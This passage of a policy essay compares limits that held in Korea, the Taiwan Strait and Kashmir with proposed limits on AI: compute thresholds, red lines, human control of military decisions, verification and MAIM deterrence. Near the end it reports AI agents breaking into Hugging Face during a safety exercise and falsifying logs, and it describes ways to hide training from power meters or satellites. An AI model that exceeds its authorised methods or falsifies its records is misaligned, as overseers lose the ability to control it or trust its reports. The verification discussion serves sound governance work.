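The Line of Control has a stronger formal basis than the median line because India and Pakistan agreed to respect it in the Simla Agreement of 1972. It also limited Indian air power from 1972 until 2019, but that limit failed in a different way from the median line.

In the spring of 1999 India discovered that Pakistani troops, whom Pakistan at first described as local militants, had crossed the line and occupied mountain positions near the Indian town of Kargil. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. India sent in its air force in late May but ordered pilots not to cross the line. The order put Pakistani supply bases out of reach and restricted the directions from which pilots could attack the ridges, much as the Yalu had restricted the bombers at Antung. India kept the order even after losing two fighters and a helicopter in the first days.

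Crossing the line would have helped India, at least militarily, so others could learn something from its restraint. That restraint also won India support abroad. On 4 July President Bill Clinton and Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, issued a joint statement that called for steps to restore the line, and the Pakistani troops withdrew or lost their positions over the following weeks. Pakistan's large-scale violation ended up strengthening the line.

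In September 2016, after an attack on one of its army bases, India announced that its soldiers had raided militant camps across the line. Pakistan denied that any raid had taken place, which spared it the need to respond. By Carson's reasoning, the denial also kept the raid from counting as a full breach.

Neither government could deny what happened in 2019. On 14 February a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. On 26 February Indian aircraft crossed the Line of Control and bombed a site near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory outside Kashmir. It was the first Indian air strike across the line since the war of 1971. India called the strike "non-military", meaning that it was aimed at militants and not at Pakistan's armed forces. The next day Pakistani aircraft struck back across the line and shot down an Indian fighter. Pakistan captured the pilot and returned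 him on 1 March.

After that, both sides had a precedent for air strikes across the line without a general war. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 7 May India attacked nine sites, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province and far from the disputed territory. Four days of missile and drone attacks followed, in which India also struck Pakistani air bases, before a ceasefire on 10 May. Prime Minister Narendra Modi then said that India would answer future terrorist attacks in the same way, which turned the precedent into a policy.

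So a limit that held through a war in 1999 was gone by 2025, and each Indian strike went deeper than the last. But part of it may remain. In the air battle of 7 May, by most accounts, pilots on both sides fired long-range missiles from their own airspace. If so, both air forces still limited where they flew, though not where their weapons landed. Neither army tried to take and hold ground across the Line of Control.

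### Breaches, small crossings and denials

The median line and the Line of Control failed in different ways, which affects how the other side can respond. India's strike in 2019 happened on a known date and everyone could see it, so Pakistan could answer within a day and the two governments could treat the exchange as finished. A dramatic breach invites a reply, and sometimes the reply saves the line, as at Kargil. The danger is that if a breach goes unpunished or has milder consequences than people feared, the next government to consider one has less to deter it.

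Small crossings work because a reply to any one of them looks unreasonable. No government will start a war over one patrol aircraft flying a few miles past an invisible line, or over the next one. Taiwan spent more answering each flight than it would have lost by ignoring it. Acheson's dispute with the American generals over how close to the Soviet border they could bomb was similar, except that the disagreement was within the stronger side and Truman could settle it.

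Openly denying a line seems, on its own, to do less to weaken it. China respected the median line for decades without ever acknowledging it. Dulles called the distinction between atomic and other weapons false, and the tradition of not using atomic weapons outlived him. In April 2025 Pakistan said it might suspend the Simla Agreement, but its army did not then march across the Line of Control. A denial can, however, change how people understand the next crossing. After a foreign ministry has said that a line doesn't exist, its government can't plausibly explain an aircraft on the wrong side as a navigation error, or apologize for it as the United States did for its raid in Siberia.

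In the Taiwan Strait all of these happened, and the order may have mattered. Beijing denied that the line existed in 2020, crossed it on a large scale in 2022 under cover of a political crisis, and then kept crossing until the crossings were no longer news. The officers in Young's model could break a limit by making two mistakes close together. China sent 302 aircraft across in a month and hundreds more by the end of the year, so an officer who had heard about even a small sample of those flights would have expected the next one to cross too.

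## Lines proposed for AI and what makes them stand out

The American general who drew the median line could place it between the two shores of a strait. Artificial intelligence offers fewer natural places to draw a line. Researchers mostly measure AI systems by their test scores, the length of the tasks they can finish, or the amount of computing used to build them. All of these rise without an obvious break, and a system that scores 61 on a test is not different in kind from one that scores 60. Lawmakers, scientists and campaigners have proposed limits anyway, and in September 2026 the United States and China opened talks on AI. Without a natural boundary, people have to make a stopping place conspicuous themselves, as American officers did in 1945 when they wrote the 38th parallel into an order and sent it to Moscow.

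### A number copied from law to law

Developers train an AI model by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to make it better at predicting text or solving problems. Training runs are usually measured by how many arithmetic calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), they take. A compute threshold is a legal or proposed limit stated in FLOP.

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations. The order did not explain the figure, and no known model had reached it at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the leading model of that year, so the threshold was roughly five times GPT-4's total.

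Weeks later, European Union negotiators settled on 10^25 for the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model above that threshold poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. The European Commission said at the time that the threshold would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Most of the gap between the two numbers exists because the US government wanted to hear about the next generation of models, while the EU wanted to regulate the current one.

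Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but other lawmakers had already begun to copy its number.

| Law or proposal | Threshold | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | 10^26 | The developer reports to the government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | The developer must assess and reduce risks |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 10^26, if training cost over $100 million | The developer must be able to shut the model down, among other duties |
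| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | The developer publishes safety information and reports serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed 2025 | 10^26 | Much the same, from January 2027 |
| South Korea's decree under its AI Basic Act, 2026 | 10^26 | The developer must assess and manage risks |
| Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 | 10^27 | Nobody may train the model |
| Draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025 | 10^24 | Nobody may train the model |

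Five of these eight documents use 10^26, so two drawn at random would agree 36 percent of the time. This overstates how often people would choose the same number independently, because Biden's order came first and the later lawmakers had read it.

Among lawmakers, 10^26 operations already looks like a convention in David Lewis's sense. A company that has to obey both California and New York would rather count its training compute once, so each state has a reason to use the other's number, and 2 × 10^26 would have served just as well. But this convention only settles who has to file reports. Nobody expects a company to stop at 10^26 the way Schelling's armies expect each other to stop at the river. Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's xAI passed 10^26 with Grok 3, released in February 2025, and no law forbade this. Only the last two documents in the table would require anyone to stop, and their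 numbers differ by a factor of a thousand.

An administrative line can later become a real limit, as old provincial boundaries did in Carter and Goemans's study of borders. If the United States and China ever wanted to cap the size of training runs, 10^26 operations would be as familiar a line as those boundaries were. American companies already have to know when they reach it, and regulators have practice counting operations.

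### What is wrong with a round number

The weakness of 10^26 is that it stands out from 7 × 10^25 but not from 10^25 or 10^27, since every power of ten is equally round. In this respect, powers of ten resemble the roads on Schelling's map rather than the river.

Users would notice no change in a model at the threshold, either. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, 100,000 of them would do 9 × 10^25 in 26 days and 1.1 × 10^26 in 32. Only the 32-day model would cross the 10^26 line, and nobody who used both models could tell which one had.

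Two governments that wrote down the same number might also count differently. The Commission's 2025 guidelines include the computing a developer uses to generate artificial text for training. California's law counts the original training run and later modifications, and doesn't mention artificial text. A company that used 8 × 10^25 for training and 3 × 10^25 to generate the text would be over 10^26 by the European count, but could argue that it was under by the Californian one.

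The performance that a developer can reach with a fixed amount of computing also rises over time. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 could be matched three years later with only about 4 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. The Yalu stayed in place throughout the Korean War, but a compute threshold has to be lowered if it is to keep marking the same level of performance. Lawmakers can do this, and California's law requires state officials to review the definition every year, but each revision loses some of the familiarity that made the number worth copying.

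The two sides would also want different numbers, just as the two sides in Korea wanted different armistice lines. The United States has more and better chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own. A low cap on training would therefore restrict American companies more than Chinese ones, so Beijing would probably like 10^25 better than Washington would.

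Washington enforces a limit on the AI chips China can buy. According to Bessent, the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip. A chip model stands out more clearly as a limit than an amount of computation, because Nvidia sells a few distinct products and everyone in the trade knows them by name. But the US imposes this limit on China, which has no matching restraint to offer in return. Chinese companies could also get round it by renting computing power in other countries, so on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted their remote access to advanced chips there.

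### Lists of forbidden acts

A government could forbid certain behaviors or uses of a model instead of limiting its size. Scientists and campaigners usually call such limits "red lines".

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing under the name International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on five red lines for AI. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian who helped invent modern AI methods, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists. In September 2025, as world leaders gathered at the UN General Assembly, more than 200 public figures and over 70 organisations issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers published eight examples, though the call itself didn't choose the lines.

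| Act to forbid | Beijing scientists, 2024 | Global Call's examples, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system copying or improving itself without human approval | Yes | Yes |
| Helping people to make weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes |
| Carrying out serious cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Unduly increasing its own power | Yes | No |
| Misleading its designers or regulators about these abilities | Yes | No |
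| Deciding to launch nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| Killing people without meaningful human control | No | Yes |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | No | Yes |
| Posing as a human being | No | Yes |
| Running with no way to switch it off at once | No | Yes |

Three acts appear on both lists. If two drafters each picked a line at random, one from each list, they would name the same act three times in 40. Real drafters would match more often, since they would choose the acts they found most alarming, which are probably these three. Governments may think so too. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent expected talks with China to cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, which are close to the same three subjects.

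These lines name subjects, but a limit needs a clear boundary. The Beijing scientists' statement uses words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", which leave each reader to decide how much is too much. Schelling thought "some gas" failed as a limit for this reason. The line on self-improvement has an exact condition, human approval, but a company that uses its models to write code for the next model can always say that a person approved it.

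A real incident shows how much such wording leaves open to interpretation. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the American government's broadcaster VOA, describes how nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. The Beijing scientists' line forbids AI systems to carry out cyberattacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Whether those agents crossed it depends on what Hugging Face lost and on what counts as equivalent harm. They would clearly have broken a rule that no AI agent may enter a computer system without its owner's permission.

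A third appeal, published in October 2025, was the simplest. Its signatories, again including Bengio and Yao, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. "No superintelligence" is a simple rule like "no gas", but superintelligence is harder to recognise than gas. People who agreed on the ban could still disagree for years about whether a particular system was superintelligent.

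The American government has since made the word "superintelligence" harder to use. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all artificial intelligence, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November 2026 for a ban on "artificial superintelligence". She was using the term in a sense that her government had abandoned two months before.

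### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have put in writing one limit on AI. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Peru, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the statement in their accounts of the meeting.

American, British and French diplomats had made the same pledge for their own countries in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to match it. So the Lima statement began as one side's open proposal, like the letter R in Schelling's puzzle, and China accepted it six months later.

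The governments could agree to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands because that limit rests on two old distinctions, one between people and machines and the other between nuclear and other weapons. As far as anyone outside the governments knows, no country has broken it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders, and by most accounts even Perimeter left the last step to officers in a bunker.

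The rule also requires little sacrifice, since neither government is known to have wanted to hand a launch decision to a computer. Its unbroken record is therefore weak evidence of restraint.

The Lima statement also leaves a large gap. A president who is told that missiles are on the way may have only minutes to decide. If an AI system detected the missiles, judged the warning reliable and recommended a response, the president would still control the decision in the statement's sense. The 2022 pledge was wider, covering human involvement in all actions critical to "informing" a decision as well as to carrying it out.

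The Lima statement covered two of the nine countries with nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's full list of results from the next summit in Washington, does not repeat the statement, though it mentions Iran's nuclear programme.

### The talks of autumn 2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. They later returned to the subject in trade negotiations. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing the commerce ministry, that the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism during the eighth round of talks, held in the United States in September 2026.

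Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for their governments to tell each other about AI incidents. Analysts expected little more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought this might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, according to VOA.

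The two governments also have to draw a line between incidents they report through the channel and those they don't. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that the trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

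Chan's version matches what leaders care about. Triolo's is easier to apply, because access is either authorised or not, and an engineer can report unauthorised access before anyone has added up the damage. But it would also produce many more reports. A middle course would be to name the places covered, such as hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents to it.

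The channel could help a limit to last, because a government whose AI agents had entered a foreign hospital's computers by mistake would need some way to admit it, as the United States did after its raid in Siberia. The channel is not itself a limit, since reporting an accident doesn't oblige anyone to stop doing anything.

Bessent described the plans more fully in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, reports that he expects the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology. The exchange on testing could produce something that both sides recognise, because a developer either tested a model before release or didn't, although what counts as a test is less clear-cut.

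### "Any" decision or "major" ones

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

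This goes well beyond Lima, because launching nuclear weapons is one military decision among thousands. But Bessent described two different limits. The first, which covers any decision, is stricter and plainer than the second, and armies crossed it long ago. The American navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find, track and fire at an incoming missile without human approval, because a person would be too slow.

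The second limit allows for guns like that, but only by using the word "major", which it leaves undefined, as Acheson did when he wrote about air attacks from Manchuria. The bombers he was worried about would at least have been visible when they came. An army that lost 50 soldiers to a swarm of small drones might call the attack a major operation, while the army that sent the drones might call it a skirmish. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation would be enough.

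The word "involved" is as vague as "major", since it covers an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in ten minutes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He added that China's army wants AI so that it can act faster than its enemies. Keeping a person in each decision slows an army down, so this limit, unlike the one agreed at Lima, would require an army to give something up.

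Only Bessent's word supports the agreement so far. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. Xi's recorded words were broader and not specifically military. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

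Trump's aims are harder to establish. He said that both leaders favoured regulation, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but VOA quotes him as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The Chinese foreign ministry wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI. These positions are compatible only if Trump doesn't see a limit between Washington and Beijing as global regulation, which is a reason to keep the limit short and bilateral.

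The new American chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect them, among other things, to strain relations. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding about military use. He may be right, since the two sides in Korea also kept their limits while fighting as hard as they could within them.

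### Would two drafters write the same thing?

Officials in Washington and Beijing have published separate accounts of the same meetings. This comes close to Schelling's test, in which each side writes down a limit separately, though nobody has asked them to take it.

In September the Chinese and American accounts were almost identical. Xinhua's English text says that the countries agreed to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has the same phrase with "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". One version put the next exchange "in November" and the other "by November". Diplomats had presumably agreed on the text beforehand, so the match shows little about what either side would have written alone. The White House said that the leaders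 had agreed to use the new term, "super intelligence", but Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and went on writing "artificial intelligence".

That disagreement is harmless while they are only exchanging views, but it would matter in a limit. If a treaty barred "SI" from launching an attack, a Chinese lawyer could ask whether the term covered a simple targeting program or only the far more powerful systems that everyone else took it to mean.

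In November the two sides reported the same conversation without an agreed text, which is nearer to Schelling's test. Both put human control at the centre, though Bessent's rule covered military operations and Xi's principle covered all AI. So a person in charge seems to be what officials in both capitals think of first, much as the players trying to meet in New York thought of Grand Central.

The two drafters would probably not propose the same limit on compute. An American might well write 10^26, since that figure is in US law. China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, depend on whether a company offers its service to the public and contain no such number. A Chinese drafter who badly wanted to match would copy the American figure, but one who also cared about China's position would have a reason to write a lower one or leave numbers out.

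I expect both sides to include biological weapons and cyberattacks among the forbidden acts, but to differ on exactly what counts as each. Chinese and Western scientists did produce a shared list in 2024, but they wrote it together in person, so it doesn't show that they would have chosen the same limits separately.

The best candidate is still the narrow rule from Lima that only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons. Two people who had never met could write it in almost the same words, and each could be fairly sure that the other would think of it. The broader rule that only a human may decide to attack is just as short, but the armies that would have to keep it are already building weapons that break it.

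Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they put the Shenzhen understanding in writing there, the two sides will have to choose between "any" and "major".

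## Whether the conditions that held in Korea hold for AI

Whichever word Trump and Xi choose in Miami, it won't be enough on its own to make an army keep to it. In Korea, a clear limit lasted only where governments also had reasons to respect it and some way to tell whether the enemy was respecting it. Judging by the record, six conditions helped, although none held completely.

| Condition | Where it held in Korea | Where it fell short |
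|---|---|---|
| Both sides want a limit | Washington and Moscow both feared a general war | Stalin told Mao not to fear one |
| A crossing is visible | People in Manchuria could see American planes | Chinese armies crossed the Yalu unnoticed in October 1950 |
| Others can trace it to a state | The United States admitted stray raids | Soviet pilots fought in secret |
| Each side controls its own forces | Washington disciplined the pilots who raided Siberia | MacArthur dropped his limit at the waist |
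| The other side can answer in kind | Each side had rear bases that the other could attack | China had no atomic bomb |
| "None" is still available as a limit | Nobody had used an atomic bomb since 1945 | "Well clear" of the Soviet border named no distance |

China could not have retaliated with atomic weapons, and the United States still didn't use them, so a limit on AI would not need to meet all six conditions. But a limit that failed to meet most of them would have little in common with the limits that lasted in Korea.

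### Do both governments want a limit?

Washington and Beijing share some dangers that neither could exploit, such as an AI agent that nobody controls. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries' new dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A similar fear, of a war that both would lose, restrained Washington and Moscow in 1951.

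But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 19 November he told the APEC summit that some elements of AI were bad and needed careful handling, but that he would not allow anything that could control it or hold it back, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the lead of American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, Reuters reported.

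Governments that want to win can still prefer a limited contest, as they did in Korea. But Truman's generals could picture the wider war they were avoiding, because they had fought in a world war that ended five years earlier. Nobody has lived through a catastrophe caused by AI, and officials who doubt that one is coming have little reason to accept limits to prevent it. For now, the US government seems willing to limit some uses of AI, such as launching nuclear weapons, but not how powerful AI becomes.

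### Seeing a crossing

Radar or an enemy pilot could detect a plane over the Yalu, and people on the ground could report its bombs. An AI company trains a model inside a building that, from the street, looks much like one where computers answer customers' questions.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines verification as checking whether a claim is true. Under a tacit limit, neither side makes a claim, so a government can only watch its rival from outside and draw its own conclusions. Many of the methods researchers propose need the rival's consent.

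Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from going anywhere else, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to need less computing. Satellites recognise data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. This method is reliable above about 10 megawatts, the size of a site with some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller sites.

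If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations, 29 days to reach 10^25, and less than three days to reach 10^24. Satellites would therefore help enforce a cap of 10^26, because a developer in a hurry would need a site large enough to notice. They would help much less with a cap of 10^24, which a site too small to notice could exceed within three days. Each time governments lowered a cap to keep up with better training methods, hidden sites would become harder to find.

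Counting chips may work better than looking for buildings. Epoch AI has located the facilities that house about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, and a government with spies and inspectors could find more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips because rogue data centres would be hard to detect.

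Tracking chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Governments would then have better information about chips than the Americans had about Soviet aircraft in 1950. But tracking would require cooperation from the countries with the factories, and China is building its own chip industry. Chips also pass through other countries, and Mint reports that the American rules of November 2026 increased scrutiny of exports to several of these countries.

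A determined government might still hide a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds it technically feasible to put the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed and train a model there. Satellites could probably spot the construction, but the site would be much harder to detect once built. The main obstacle is that large training runs need constant hands-on repairs, which are extremely difficult underwater and might reveal the site.

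Where inspectors do know about a site, they can learn a lot from its electricity supply. Chips training a large model repeat the same cycle together about once a second, drawing more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results. Chips answering users' questions have no such steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on the supply cable could detect this rhythm. Because the rhythm drifts as parts slow down or overheat, they used a method from sonar for tracking a tone that changes pitch.

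When the operator didn't try to hide training runs, the method caught at least 96 percent of them from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, a site that trained nothing would still set off about three alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine readings. By combining a full day of readings, Kimpson and colleagues cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent, or about one false alarm a day across 1,000 such sites.

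Of the eight ways of hiding tested, only one beat the method. It varied the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree, and over a day it escaped detection in 13 percent of runs. In small trials, the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to get an equally good model this way, so a run that would normally take 10^26 operations would take between 1.9 × 10^26 and 3.7 × 10^26. These results come from simulated power data, and other machines with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

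Such a meter works even if the operator is untrustworthy, but someone has to let a foreign inspector attach it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that, in the longer term, verification methods that can withstand highly capable AI working against them may be very hard to build.

These methods are all meant to detect chips and training, but the limit the two governments have put in writing is about who makes a decision. No satellite or power meter can show whether a person or a program would decide to launch China's missiles. A drone strike looks the same from below whether or not an officer approved it. A bomber that crossed the Yalu visibly broke the limit, but an army could let machines make its decisions for years before anyone abroad found out.

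### Whose crossing was it?

Most large training runs would be fairly easy to trace. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are attributed to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Owners don't always use the chips themselves, though. Chinese companies have rented computing power in other countries, so a run in one country's data centre could be training a model for another.

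AI attacks would be harder to trace. Bessent said in the same interview that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. But leading Chinese firms increasingly publish their models for anyone to download, so the use of a Chinese model doesn't imply a Chinese attacker. American intelligence had a similar problem with the Russian-built jets over Korea, because the make of a plane didn't identify its pilot, and solved it by finding out who the pilots were. There may be no equivalent way to identify who is running a downloaded model on rented computers, unless the attacker makes a mistake.

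### Agents that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the computers of outside organisations without being told to. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, each disclosed such incidents. The best known is the attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents.

As when American pilots strafed Manchuria and Siberia by mistake, nobody in charge had ordered the agents' attack, and the people responsible eventually admitted it. But the pilots had lost their way, while the agents were working on the tasks their developers had set and used a method that nobody had authorised. In that respect the agents were more like MacArthur, who went past the limit he had been given to finish his task.

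In Young's model, two officers straying close together could end a limit, but their mistakes were unrelated, so a given pair strayed together only once in 10,000 times. Copies of one AI model share the same flaws. If each copy strays once in 100 times, and the second strays nine times out of ten when the first does, the pair strays together about once in 110 times, which is 90 times as often as the officers. With many copies in use, a single flaw could therefore produce enough crossings in one night to persuade a rival that the limit was gone.

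Developers have some advantages over an air force. They can switch off every copy of a model at once, review records of what each one did, and change the model before running it again. The records are not always reliable, however, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of them. Both companies paused some of their training or testing after the incidents. They lost time and money by doing so, which made the pauses better evidence of good faith than an apology, much as Washington's punishment of its own officers had been in 1950.

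Governments have less control over private AI companies than Truman had over his pilots, and a president may not hear of an accident until the developer chooses to report it. The Hugging Face attack did not test how a rival government would react, because the developer and the victim were both based in the United States. If American AI agents had broken into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would have had to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered it.

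### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In Korea, each side had bases that the other could bomb. If China broke a cap on training, American companies could reply in kind by breaking it too, but that would end the cap without necessarily hurting China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, describes a harsher reply.

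The idea of mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could still devastate the other after being struck first. Under MAIM, a state doesn't make an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

The sabotage would come in steps. A government might begin by covertly disrupting a rival's project, then attack it openly through computer networks, then strike the data centres with weapons, and finally threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI. Starting small gives the rival chances to back down. The threat of sabotage is also meant to push states into accepting inspections. The proposal recommends building data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

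Under MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence or the arrangements in Korea, a government attacks first, to stop a rival from becoming too strong to retaliate against. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make this point in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say that because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, it doesn't require anyone to know who carried out the sabotage, since a government that expects its project to fail is deterred whoever would sabotage it.

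### The argument over the red line

Critics object that nobody can say where MAIM's line lies. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* starts from nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is a clear red line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks at the example Hendrycks has given, a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human help. The fear is that such systems would keep building better successors, a process MAIM's supporters call "intelligence recursion".

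MIRI argues that this line comes too late, because a state that can already run such a fleet may be very close to an overwhelming advantage. It also expects states to approach the line in small steps, as AI systems do a little more of the research each year, and no one step justifies a strike. Drawing the line earlier doesn't help much, since a model trained to program well is also better at AI research, whether or not anyone intended that. A foreign government also can't easily see any of this. MAIM relies on threats to win inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when to make the threat.

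Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully autonomous research by a huge fleet of AI systems is a usable line, and that most projections have superintelligence following months to years later, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Laws restrain people even when they use vague words such as "reasonable." Governments can clarify their meaning in talks, and if talks fail, they can use a small act of sabotage to signal that the other side has gone too far.

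Korea offers some support for this reply, since the "major" air attack that Acheson left undefined never came. But Chinese commanders could at least tell fighters over North Korea from bombers over Pusan. The difference between a company whose AI systems do most of its research and one whose systems do all of it is less visible.

MAIM's supporters also concede that most people don't yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, though they expect this to change as governments come to understand the danger. Until it does, a state whose data centre is destroyed will think its rival has started a war, not enforced a limit. In Schelling's terms, the shared expectation that would give the line its authority doesn't exist yet.

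Even a clear line would need a threat strong enough to protect it. MIRI thinks sabotage would only delay a project. Developers keep earlier versions of a model and can return to them, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. The more a government values winning, the less the threat of delay deters it. A government that values winning at 100 and whose project costs 10 will go ahead if it thinks its chance of success is above 10 percent, so sabotage that cuts the chance from 60 to 30 percent won't stop it. If winning is worth 1,000, sabotage has to push the chance below 1 percent.

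A rival can also threaten to destroy other things that government values. If those are worth 40 to it, a 30 percent chance at a prize of 100 is no longer worth taking. But the rival is then threatening a wider war, which the limit was supposed to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the same danger if AI projects become resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, because missile strikes would be the only threat left. It concludes that deterrence would probably slow AI rather than stop it for good.

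Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop AI. A state determined to race would have to spend money defending its project, and a threat aimed at the riskiest methods might steer it towards safer ones.

Another critic is more worried that governments will misjudge their rivals. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits, describes a scenario in which American officials see China buying chips for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that it is racing to superintelligence. Officials might also miss a real breakthrough in methods. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a strong model built far more cheaply than its American rivals, which they could not have predicted by counting chips. Each government knows that the other may panic, which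 gives both a reason to strike first.

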